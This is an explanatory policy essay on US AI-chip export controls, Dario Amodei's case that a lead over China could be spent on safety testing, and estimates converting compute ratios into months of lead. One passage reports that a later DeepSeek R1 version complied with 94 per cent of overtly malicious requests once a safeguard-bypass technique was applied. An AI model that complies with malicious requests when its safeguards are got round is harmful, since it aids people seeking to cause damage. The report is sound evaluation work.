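# Chip Export Controls Instead of Relaxed Safety Practice as an Answer to Chinese AI Competition

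## What are the chip export controls, and why does China come up in arguments about AI safety practice?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the specialised chips that developers use to build and run the most capable AI models. These export controls require sellers to get a government licence before shipping listed chips, chipmaking tools or related services to listed countries or firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls.

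Officials first defended the controls mainly on military grounds. The controls have since also become part of a dispute about how careful American AI developers can be while competing with China. Critics of AI safety measures say that a developer who tests its models at length, and delays the dangerous ones, will lose to Chinese rivals. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, responded to this argument in early 2025, soon after the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. He said that withholding chips could preserve an American lead, and that developers could use part of that lead for safety work.

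### Why frontier models need so many chips

Compute is the computing power used to make and run AI models. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes far more compute than any single chip can supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, performs roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so one H100 running at full speed would need about 8,000 years. A hundred thousand of them would need about a month, and longer in practice, because chips that share a job spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

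Developers buy chips on that scale. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading machines held more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. The largest site Epoch AI lists, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion.

Developers use these chips for training, which is making a model, and inference, which is running it for users or for further research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025 and used about half for research and training and half for serving users. Calculation speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves on and off the chip, usually limits inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the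 Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A chip can therefore be poor at training and very good at inference, and Nvidia has made use of this.

Very few firms can supply the best chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government does not let it sell those machines to China. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, judges that this restriction should in principle keep China from making two- and three-nanometre chips. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, is still at the seven-nanometre generation, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Nvidia last used that generation for a chip it released in 2020.

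### How a control works

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets a performance threshold, and exporters need a licence to sell any chip above it to China, whatever the brand or intended use. BIS usually reviews applications for Chinese buyers under a "presumption of denial", but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the bureau can still approve them case by case. This discretion allowed the Trump administration to let Nvidia sell particular chips to China in 2025 without changing the thresholds.

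BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names firms to which exporters may not send many kinds of goods without a licence. The list is easy to get around because it covers only the companies and subsidiaries it names. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, was already on the list when it sold its Honor phone business to a government-backed consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed buying American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service.

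Separate rules cover chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in every leading AI chip. Without these rules, China could respond to a ban on finished chips by buying the machines and parts to make its own. Because TSMC and ASML are not American companies, the controls rely heavily on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

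### The rules from 2022 to 2025, and the chips that fitted under them

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that both exceeded 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, according to *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022). The rule also stopped American tools and staff from supporting Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory. Kendler, then in charge of export administration at BIS, said that the United States had previously tried to keep a relative advantage over competitors and would now seek "as large of a lead as possible".

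The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so a company could avoid them by designing a chip that failed one. Nvidia slowed the links on its two best chips to 400 gigabytes a second, left their calculating speed largely unchanged, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained on H800s. The slower links were a modest handicap. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that Anthropic had noticed "quite early" that there were ways to train around them.

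In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping the test for links. It kept a measure of raw speed, total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. (The old limit of 300 at 16 bits becomes 4,800 on this scale.) It added a second measure, performance density, which divides the first by the area of the chip in square millimetres and so picks out chips made with the most advanced processes. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sets out the cut-offs for data-centre chips:

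- A chip needs a full licence if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- Below that lies a band in which the exporter must notify BIS 25 days before shipping to China. A chip falls into the band if it scores at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.
- Anything lower can go freely, unless the buyer is on the Entity List.

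The 2023 rules also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so one in Germany or Saudi Arabia could no longer buy controlled chips without a licence. The rules did not stop Chinese firms from remotely renting such chips in other companies' data centres, a gap that CSET expected BIS to address the following year.

Nvidia made the H20 in response to the new cut-offs. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its speed as 296 trillion operations a second and its density as 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. The speed is for 8-bit numbers, so the H20's score is 296 × 8, or 2,368. That is 32 points below 2,400, and the density is a little below 3.2, so the chip fell below even the notification band.

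BIS announced the rules on 17 October. By 9 November, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported, Nvidia already had samples of its new chips for China, one of which, the H20, was over 20 per cent faster than the banned H100 at inference with language models. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's calculating speed, but it had plenty of memory bandwidth, which matters for inference and which the 2023 cut-offs did not measure. That omission may have looked minor when BIS wrote the rules. It mattered more once developers began to rely on inference to improve their models as well as to serve users, a change that IFP's *The H20 Problem* cited in calling for a block on H20 shipments.

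The next package, in December 2024, dealt mostly with China's ability to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking tool and 3 types of software, and 140 additions to the Entity List.

A month later the outgoing Biden administration tried to control where AI chips went worldwide. Its "diffusion rule" sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy without limit, while China, Russia and a few others stayed under the presumption of denial. Most countries fell in between, and for them the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described a cap equivalent to 50,000 advanced chips per country for buyers without special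 approval. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence. The rule aimed to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, whether by smuggling or by rental.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the decision in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) on the grounds that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The earlier controls on China stayed in place.

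### What safety practice is and what it costs

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce a model's dangers. Before release, its staff may test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical infrastructure. They train it to refuse requests for such help, guard its weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) against theft, and sometimes delay a release to fix a problem. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy setting out which tests and safeguards apply at each level of danger. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make a modest version of this mandatory by requiring large developers to publish such a policy and report serious incidents.

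Tests like these need specialist staff and some compute, but they cost little compared with a frontier training run. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, guesses that a large developer could reproduce the work of two leading outside testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, for about $25 million a year. That is at most 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion or more the essay expects a coming model to cost to train. The essay reports that people at AI companies said complexity, personnel and delay would raise the true figure tenfold, to around 1 per cent. These are rough numbers from private conversations, and they cover only what the laws require. A developer that took the dangers seriously enough to go beyond the legal requirements might spend much more.

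The larger burden is delay. A finished model that sits unreleased for six months uses hardly any compute, but rivals keep building in that time. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer that stopped work for six months would return to compete with models trained on more than twice the compute of its own last one. Holding back a release while training the next model sets a developer back less, though it still loses customers, revenue and what it would have learned from the model's use.

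### The China objection

The objection starts from that delay. If American developers slow down for safety and Chinese developers do not, the American lead shrinks and, with enough delay, disappears. Powerful AI would bring military and economic strength to whoever has it first, so the United States would have handed that strength to an authoritarian rival. On this view, American caution would also leave everyone less safe, including the people who asked for it, because the most capable models would now come from developers it does not bind.

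This argument is serious and gets stronger the more one expects from AI. Someone who expects AI to transform warfare and science has far more reason to worry about China having a slightly better version than someone who thinks of it as ordinary software. Amodei, who has warned about the technology's dangers for years, told ChinaTalk that the argument, as opponents of American AI legislation put it, is "absolutely correct". He also worried that if the two countries are closely matched, it will be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, whatever the risks. People in the field call this race pressure, the incentive to cut safety practice because a rival is close.

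But the objection accounts only for the effect of safety practice on the American lead. Chip policy also changes the lead, by affecting the Chinese side. A person can therefore hold either view on what American developers should do about safety and either view on what Nvidia should be allowed to sell, which gives four possible positions.

| | Withhold chips from China | Sell chips to China |
|---|---|---|
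| **Keep safety practice** | Use the controls to widen the lead and spend part of it on care. Holder: Dario Amodei. | Be careful at home and rely on trade and faster innovation to stay ahead. No clear holder; William Reinsch comes nearest. |
| **Relax safety practice** | Speed up at home and hold China back as well. No clear holder; the Trump administration came near in spring 2025. | Speed up at home and keep the world, China included, buying American technology. Holder: David Sacks. |

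According to Astral Codex Ten, which is hostile to him, Sacks, who served as the White House's "AI and crypto czar", strongly opposes AI safety regulation and also worked to loosen the chip controls. His place in the table is approximate because someone can oppose regulation without telling developers to test less. The administration's place in spring 2025 is also approximate. It had just required a licence for the H20, and it promised to keep AI out of adversaries' hands while denouncing burdens on industry. But the burdens it meant were those of the diffusion rule, and by August it had approved H20 sales.

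In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce who once ran the export control system, calls unregulated access to AI dangerous. He also warns that strict controls cut off the revenue that pays for the next generation of American products and push buyers towards foreign substitutes. He would rather the United States "run faster" than trip its rival. But he does not recommend sales to China, because he expects that some American exports will strengthen a capable competitor.

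## What did Anthropic's leadership argue after DeepSeek?

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that it said had cost about $5.6 million to train. R1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, followed in January 2025, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) noted that the low cost challenged common assumptions about the resources a frontier model requires. The low cost also cast doubt on the chip controls, because if a Chinese firm could come close to the frontier with so little hardware, withholding chips might achieve nothing. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to get more out of limited computing power.

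Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January 2025, that DeepSeek's success made chip export controls more important. He wrote that the company had done roughly what people should have expected given falling costs.

### Why V3 was "on trend"

Amodei's case starts with scaling, the tendency of models to get steadily better as developers spend more compute on training them. To illustrate, he supposed that a $1 million model might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent, so that each 20-point gain requires a model costing ten times as much.

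Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, which Amodei calls shifting the curve. If an improvement halves the compute required, the model that solves 40 per cent of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Many of these efficiency gains are small, around 1.2 times, but occasionally one reaches 10 times. Better models are worth so much to developers that they put the savings into training them. They spend as much as before, or more, so cheaper training gives them no reason to buy fewer chips.

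Developers also occasionally change what they scale. Until 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of internet text. In 2024 they began to add a long stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to reason at length by rewarding correct answers. Spending on this stage was still so low that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a while, any company with a strong pretrained model could afford to catch up. Amodei thought R1 was an example. It essentially reproduced what OpenAI had done with its o1 model a few months earlier, and it was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed.

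Amodei took V3 more seriously because it contained real engineering advances. He compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model that had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 7 to 10 months before DeepSeek trained V3, and he said Sonnet was still the better model. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was not quite as good, and he put the difference at a factor of two in compute. A model of V3's quality should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as the American models.

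DeepSeek's reported figure, which Amodei rounded to $6 million, is an eighth of $48 million, so V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted if Sonnet cost less than $48 million. His rounding favours his case a little. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over 7 to 10 months, and doubling that for V3's lower quality gives 4.5 to 6.3. On this stricter calculation, V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost between $27 million and $38 million. "A few tens of millions" fits either version, but Anthropic has not given the exact number, so nobody outside the company can complete the calculation.

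The fourfold rate matters more than the rounding. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate a model of V3's quality should have cost about a third as much as Sonnet, and $6 million would have been a real break from the trend. Amodei used a higher figure because he thought progress had sped up and the 2020 estimate left out better hardware. Prices also suggest a faster decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after OpenAI's GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost users about a tenth as much, a drop of roughly sixfold a year. These are prices for using a model rather than costs of training one, but they make the fourfold rate look reasonable.

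### From 50,000 chips to millions

The $6 million paid for one training run, not for the hardware or the experiments behind V3. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, though DeepSeek had not confirmed this. Amodei put the cost of the chips at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American developers had only two or three times as many.

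DeepSeek reportedly had a mix of H800, H20 and H100 chips. It could have bought the H800s legally until October 2023, and the H20 was still legal to sell to China in January 2025, though Amodei wanted the government to ban it. The H100 had never been legal to sell there. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek reportedly had about 10,000 H100s, and he concluded that someone had smuggled them in or that a shell company had bought them abroad. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied fully with the controls.

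Amodei used the 50,000 chips to answer both complaints about the controls. With that many, he argued, DeepSeek did not have much less compute than its American rivals, so scarcity could not be the main reason for its ingenuity, contrary to what Brookings had suggested. The controls were also not designed to stop a purchase of that size, though he expected them to stop purchases of millions of chips. He argued that a billion dollars of trade can stay hidden, but that it is hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. At the price he gave for DeepSeek's chips, a million would cost $20 billion.

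A hostile Substack essay, *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by alleging that DeepSeek had smuggled chips while insisting that the controls worked. The two claims are compatible, because export controls can let 10,000 chips through and still block a million. But this means the success he claimed lay mostly in the future, since DeepSeek's 50,000 chips could not show whether the controls would stop an attempt to buy a million.

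Amodei cared about that larger number because he expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought such AI would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that several American companies would have the chips and money. If China also got millions of chips, the United States and China would both have these systems, which he called a bipolar world. China might then pull ahead, since it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a huge industrial base. If China did not get the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time, with only the United States and its allies having these systems. A temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems could help build better ones. Amodei called well-enforced controls the only thing that could keep millions of chips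 out of China.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, rejected the forecast. He doubted that the best algorithms would need anywhere near millions of chips, pointing out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. He also offered Amodei a $100,000 bet that no such AI would exist by the end of 2027. If powerful AI needs few chips, export controls cannot keep it from anyone. If it needs many chips but comes later than Amodei expects, the controls have to work for longer, and Chinese chipmakers have more time to catch up.

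### Where safety comes in

Amodei hardly mentioned safety practice in the January essay, and did not discuss testing, safeguards or delayed releases. His reasons for wanting a lead were military and political, so his argument does not depend on AI models themselves being dangerous.

He made the link to safety a week later, in his ChinaTalk interview with Jordan Schneider. He granted that the China objection is correct, then said that a country can stay ahead either by speeding up, which leaves less time to be careful, or by holding its rival back, which leaves more. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, its developers could perhaps spend six months of that lead on making their systems safe and still be a year and a half ahead.

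The example was hypothetical, but two years was also the largest lead that Amodei considered feasible, and he thought the United States should aim for it. The actual lead was much smaller, since he estimated that V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. Six months of extra care would have reduced that lead to between one and four months.

Amodei also warned that Chinese spies could steal a model's weights, which would give them the model without the compute used to train it. Chip controls do little to prevent this. He said keeping state hackers out for two years would be very challenging but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves. He described Anthropic's security at the time as strong but fairly ordinary for a technology company.

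The plan also needs a way to get American companies to slow down together. The country as a whole holds the lead over China, but each company decides for itself whether to delay a model, and one that waits six months may lose its customers to OpenAI or Google. Amodei's answer was legislation, which would bind all American developers, and he thought that even the threat of a law makes careless companies behave better. He saw no comparable way to bind both the United States and China. He favoured talks, which might make things 10 per cent safer, but he thought that only very strong evidence of danger would persuade both governments to pause. He was also unsure of his own plan, and told Schneider that it "may be futile".

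### The argument in seven premises

Put together, the essay and the interview give an argument for withholding chips instead of relaxing safety practice. It needs seven premises:

1. **Parity breeds race pressure.** If American and Chinese developers are level, both will keep pushing ahead and neglect safety practice.
2. **A lead can be spent.** If American developers are far enough ahead, they can give some months to safety practice and still be in front.
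3. **Compute decides the lead.** The side with much more compute will have the better models, even if its rival has equally good researchers.
4. **Controls decide compute.** Chinese developers can get enough chips if the United States allows the sales, and cannot if it forbids them.
5. **Leaks stay small.** Smuggling and overseas rental do not supply enough compute to close the gap.
6. **Chinese chips come too late.** China will not make enough good chips of its own before the period that matters is over.
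7. **The lead is in fact spent on safety.** American developers use the extra months for safety practice, by choice or because the law requires it, and do not use them simply to get further ahead.

Amodei argued for the premises about compute, controls, leaks and Chinese chips in some detail. His argument about Chinese chips relied on timing: he told Schneider that China would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would be 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. Most of these premises can be true to a greater or lesser degree. Somewhat larger leaks or better Chinese chips would shorten the lead without eliminating it.

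The argument also depends on its last premise, that American developers will use their lead for safety. If they never do, the controls may still be worth having for military reasons, but they no longer answer the objection that safety practice will lose the race. They only make the American side faster relative to the Chinese one. Amodei gave the least support for this premise. He said that developers might be able to use the time for safety and that a law could make them, but he did not show that they would.

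### How the case changed by June 2026

Anthropic's advice on chips stayed the same while American policy moved away from it. In written testimony for a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. He urged the government not to allow sales of the H200, a Hopper chip considerably more powerful than the H20. By January 2026 the Trump administration was moving to allow them. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

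Anthropic was less consistent about why it wanted a lead. Chhabra told the senators that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible for the sake of military strength, economic growth and democratic values. He also recommended that developers test models before release and publish the results, as part of a voluntary standard among allies, but he did not say that the lead would make this testing possible.

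Seven weeks later, Amodei returned to the safety argument in Davos, where he shared a stage with Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis expected powerful AI to take five to ten years, and Amodei, who expected it in one or two, said he would prefer Hassabis's timetable. The moderator remarked that he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei replied that adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States did not sell China the chips, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and that he was very confident the two of them could work it out.

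This version is much more optimistic than the one Amodei gave Schneider. It leaves out smuggling and China's own chips, as well as OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which would also have to slow down. Amodei didn't explain what he and Hassabis would agree to.

Amodei was more guarded in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He wrote that nobody could stop AI development or even slow it substantially, because if the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw a path only to a "slight moderation". Democracies could deny authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking tools, which would give the democracies a buffer to "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. In a footnote he limited the buffer to a few years, because after that China would make its own chips. Industry standards and regulation would deal with the race between companies inside the democracies.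 He admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected both the controls and the regulation, and he blamed the trillions of dollars at stake. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimated that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened the chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. The upper end matches the two years that Amodei had named as the limit. But Anthropic described the lead at that time as "at least several months" and conceded that such estimates are uncertain. More than a year after the DeepSeek essay, the company did not claim that the gap had grown much beyond the 7 to 10 months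 that Amodei had found with V3.

The same paper restated the worry about race pressure and extended it to governments, which might delay regulation for fear of falling behind. It also gave evidence that Chinese developers were less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a later version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These findings are good reasons to worry about a Chinese lead, but they are not evidence that American developers would use a longer lead for safety. In the scenario Anthropic hoped for, the extra months give democracies time to set rules and norms for AI, and the company did not say how many of those months its own testing might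 take.

Anthropic's position changed most on how Chinese developers get around the controls. In January 2025 Amodei took the mixture of chips at DeepSeek as a sign that the government was closing loopholes, and he took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models. A week later he told Schneider that overseas chip rental worried him less than chip sales because an American cloud company can cut off a customer at once, but he thought the government should eventually stop large-scale rental. That December, Chhabra asked Congress to close the rental loophole. By May 2026 Anthropic was calling Chinese evasion of the controls an "open secret" and said Chinese developers had stayed close through smuggling, overseas rental and distillation.

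The change was a reasonable response to new evidence, but it affects the argument. The 2025 argument relied on a prediction that leaks would stay small, while by 2026 it relied on the government to limit them through better enforcement. Distillation also complicates the claim that compute decides the lead, because it lets a developer with less compute learn from the models of one with more. Anthropic replied that distillation also takes a good deal of compute, so tighter controls would hinder it too. The company had not changed its view of Chinese chips, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

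Until June 2026, Anthropic mostly supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. That month, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such laws were no longer enough. He proposed that independent experts test every model above a certain level of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block the release of a model that failed. He also wanted tighter chip controls, coordinated among a coalition of democracies, and supported two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step.

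He did not mention the buffer in that essay, although the testing law would fill the largest gap in the argument for it. The law would make every large American developer spend some time on safety, whether or not their chief executives reached an understanding. Without the law, the last premise still depends on what companies choose to do. The essay came out before the calls in September and November 2026 to pace frontier development.

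### Does Anthropic just want weaker competitors?

Anthropic sells AI models, as do the Chinese companies that the controls are supposed to hold back. Marcus pointed out that the controls Amodei wanted would help Anthropic. Ben Norton (2025), in Geopolitical Economy Report, went further and described the aim as an American monopoly on AI. Amodei had denied in the January essay that the controls were a way to avoid competition. But some of what he told ChinaTalk supports the critics' argument. He said that Anthropic's main competitors are the companies that release strong models, and that DeepSeek's ability to keep releasing them would depend on how many chips it could get.

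Anthropic can answer that it has given up money for the same cause. In September 2025 it stopped selling its services to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported an executive's estimate that this would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. Amodei put it at several hundred million in a statement that NDTV quoted in February 2026. According to Anthropic, no other leading American developer had a similar ban. Amodei has also attacked the business of Nvidia, a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted after his remarks in Davos.

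A company that cared only about this year's revenue would not have done these things, but Anthropic may still have had a longer-term commercial motive. Refusing Chinese customers makes it harder for Chinese companies to distil Claude or build rival products on it. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic did not want American AI to help Chinese platforms win market share around the world. He meant this as a point about national strategy, but keeping those platforms from gaining share would also help Anthropic's business.

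Nvidia, which argues for selling chips to China, has at least as direct a financial interest on the other side. Anthropic's and Nvidia's motives are a good reason to be wary of figures that only they can check, such as the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the argument, though, depends on how many chips Huawei makes, how many controlled chips reach China and how far behind Chinese models are, all of which outsiders can estimate.

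## How does a lead in chips compare with the cost of safety practice?

Amodei's example of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety uses time to measure both the lead and the safety work. But export controls change how many chips each side has, and many safety rules require money and staff, so comparing the two requires a common unit. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used compute as the unit.

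Alexander started from an American lead over China of about 10x in total computing power. He then supposed that safety rules add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of a training run. An American developer that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. Selling advanced chips to China, by contrast, could cut the lead to about 2x. He concluded that anyone worried about losing to China should worry far more about chip sales than about safety rules.

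### Where the 10x, the 2 per cent and the 2x come from

The 10x is a round estimate. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the same figure for national compute capacity in May 2025, but other estimates are lower. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) put the American advantage in AI supercomputers at 5x that October. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, put the national ratio at roughly 7x in November 2026. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted chips instead of computing power and projected 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025, an advantage of about 3x. The gap in computing power is larger.

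The 2x comes from IFP's projections for 2026 if China could buy a cut-down version of Nvidia's best chip. It covers only the chips each country would add that year, so Alexander was comparing a ratio of installed chips with a ratio of new ones. The installed ratio would fall only slightly more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the two countries' combined stock tripled again and America added twice as much as China, an installed ratio of 10x would fall to about 3x within the year.

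The cost of safety rules is the least certain of the three numbers. People at AI companies suggested the first 1 per cent to Alexander as the cost of laws already passed or proposed. The second is his own guess at the cost of the next round, which he expected to include outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. He acknowledged that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that the costs of several such rules might add up.

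### Turning a compute ratio into months

Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American developer's compute and both know the same training methods. The Chinese developer can match today's American model once its effective compute has grown tenfold. If its effective compute grows fourfold a year, this will take about 20 months.

The general formula is:

lead in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

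Here ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains effective compute as the compute used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. A developer that doubles its chips and halves the compute it needs for a given result has four times the effective compute.

The table applies the formula to Alexander's numbers at three growth rates.

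| | 4x a year | 16x a year | 50x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead from a 10x compute ratio | 20 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| Lead from a 2x compute ratio | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Lead lost if training costs 2 per cent more | 5 days | under 3 days | 2 days |
| Left of the 10x lead after a six-month hold | 14 months | 4 months | 1 month |

Alexander wrote that a 10x advantage corresponds to a lead of one to two years. That implies growth of 3x to 10x a year, which is towards the slow end.

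### Which growth rate is right?

The 4x figure is Amodei's guess at how fast the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls each year. It is the right rate for a Chinese developer whose budget never grows, but real developers also spend more each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, and multiplying that by Amodei's 4x gives 14x. So even on his own estimate of efficiency, a rate of about 16x is more accurate than 4x, and a 10x compute ratio amounts to a lead of about 10 months.

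More recent estimates of efficiency gains are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold a year. Training compute also grows fivefold a year, so effective compute grows about 50-fold a year. At that rate, a 10x advantage in compute gives a lead of 7 months.

Nobody knows this rate well. Epoch AI gives an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x for the efficiency gain alone, which would put the lead from a 10x ratio between 5 and 12 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combined scores from many tests into one scale, estimated 6x, with results from 1x to 50x depending on the family of models used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2x to 6x, which together with fivefold growth in training compute makes the lead 8 to 12 months.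 MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing model, which is what a follower does. It forecast about 20x for the following year, which would cut the lead to 6 months.

Growth in training compute may also slow, because it cannot outpace the supply of chips forever. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5x a year. If training compute grew at that rate too, total growth would be 25x a year and the lead would be about 9 months.

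Wang's figures offer a rough check on the growth rate. He estimated a compute ratio of 7x and an American lead in models of six to nine months. Under the formula, those two estimates are consistent only if effective compute grows between 13x and 49x a year. At 4x a year, the lead would be 17 months, far longer than anyone observes. Two round numbers aren't enough to establish the rate, but they fit the newer estimates much better than the old one.

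The relevant growth rate is that of Chinese developers, since they are the ones catching up. Export controls can therefore lengthen a lead both by raising the compute ratio and by slowing the rate at which Chinese developers add chips.

The formula's weakest assumption is that both sides know the same methods, and it can be wrong in either direction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured efficiency gains came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. A developer with less compute gains less from such a method even if it fully understands it, so the true lead would be longer than the formula gives. However, the experiments were very small,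 and the paper extrapolated from them to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

Distillation, however, shortens the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If it narrowed the gap threefold, the lead at 50x a year would shrink from 7 months to less than 4.

### Costs in compute and costs in time

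Alexander's comparison between chip sales and safety rules does not depend on the growth rate, because the same rate divides both effects. Cutting the ratio from 10x to 2x removes about 80 times as many months of lead as adding 2 per cent to training costs. A safety rule would have to make training five times as expensive to shorten the lead as much as the chip sales would. Even if his inputs were wrong by a wide margin, chip sales would still shorten the lead more.

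But this holds only for safety practice that uses up compute or money. A developer that holds back a finished model for six months loses six months whatever the growth rate, while its lead gets shorter as growth speeds up. At 4x a year, this delay uses up as much of the lead as doubling the cost of training. At 50x a year, it uses up as much as making training seven times as expensive, which is worse than Alexander's chip sales.

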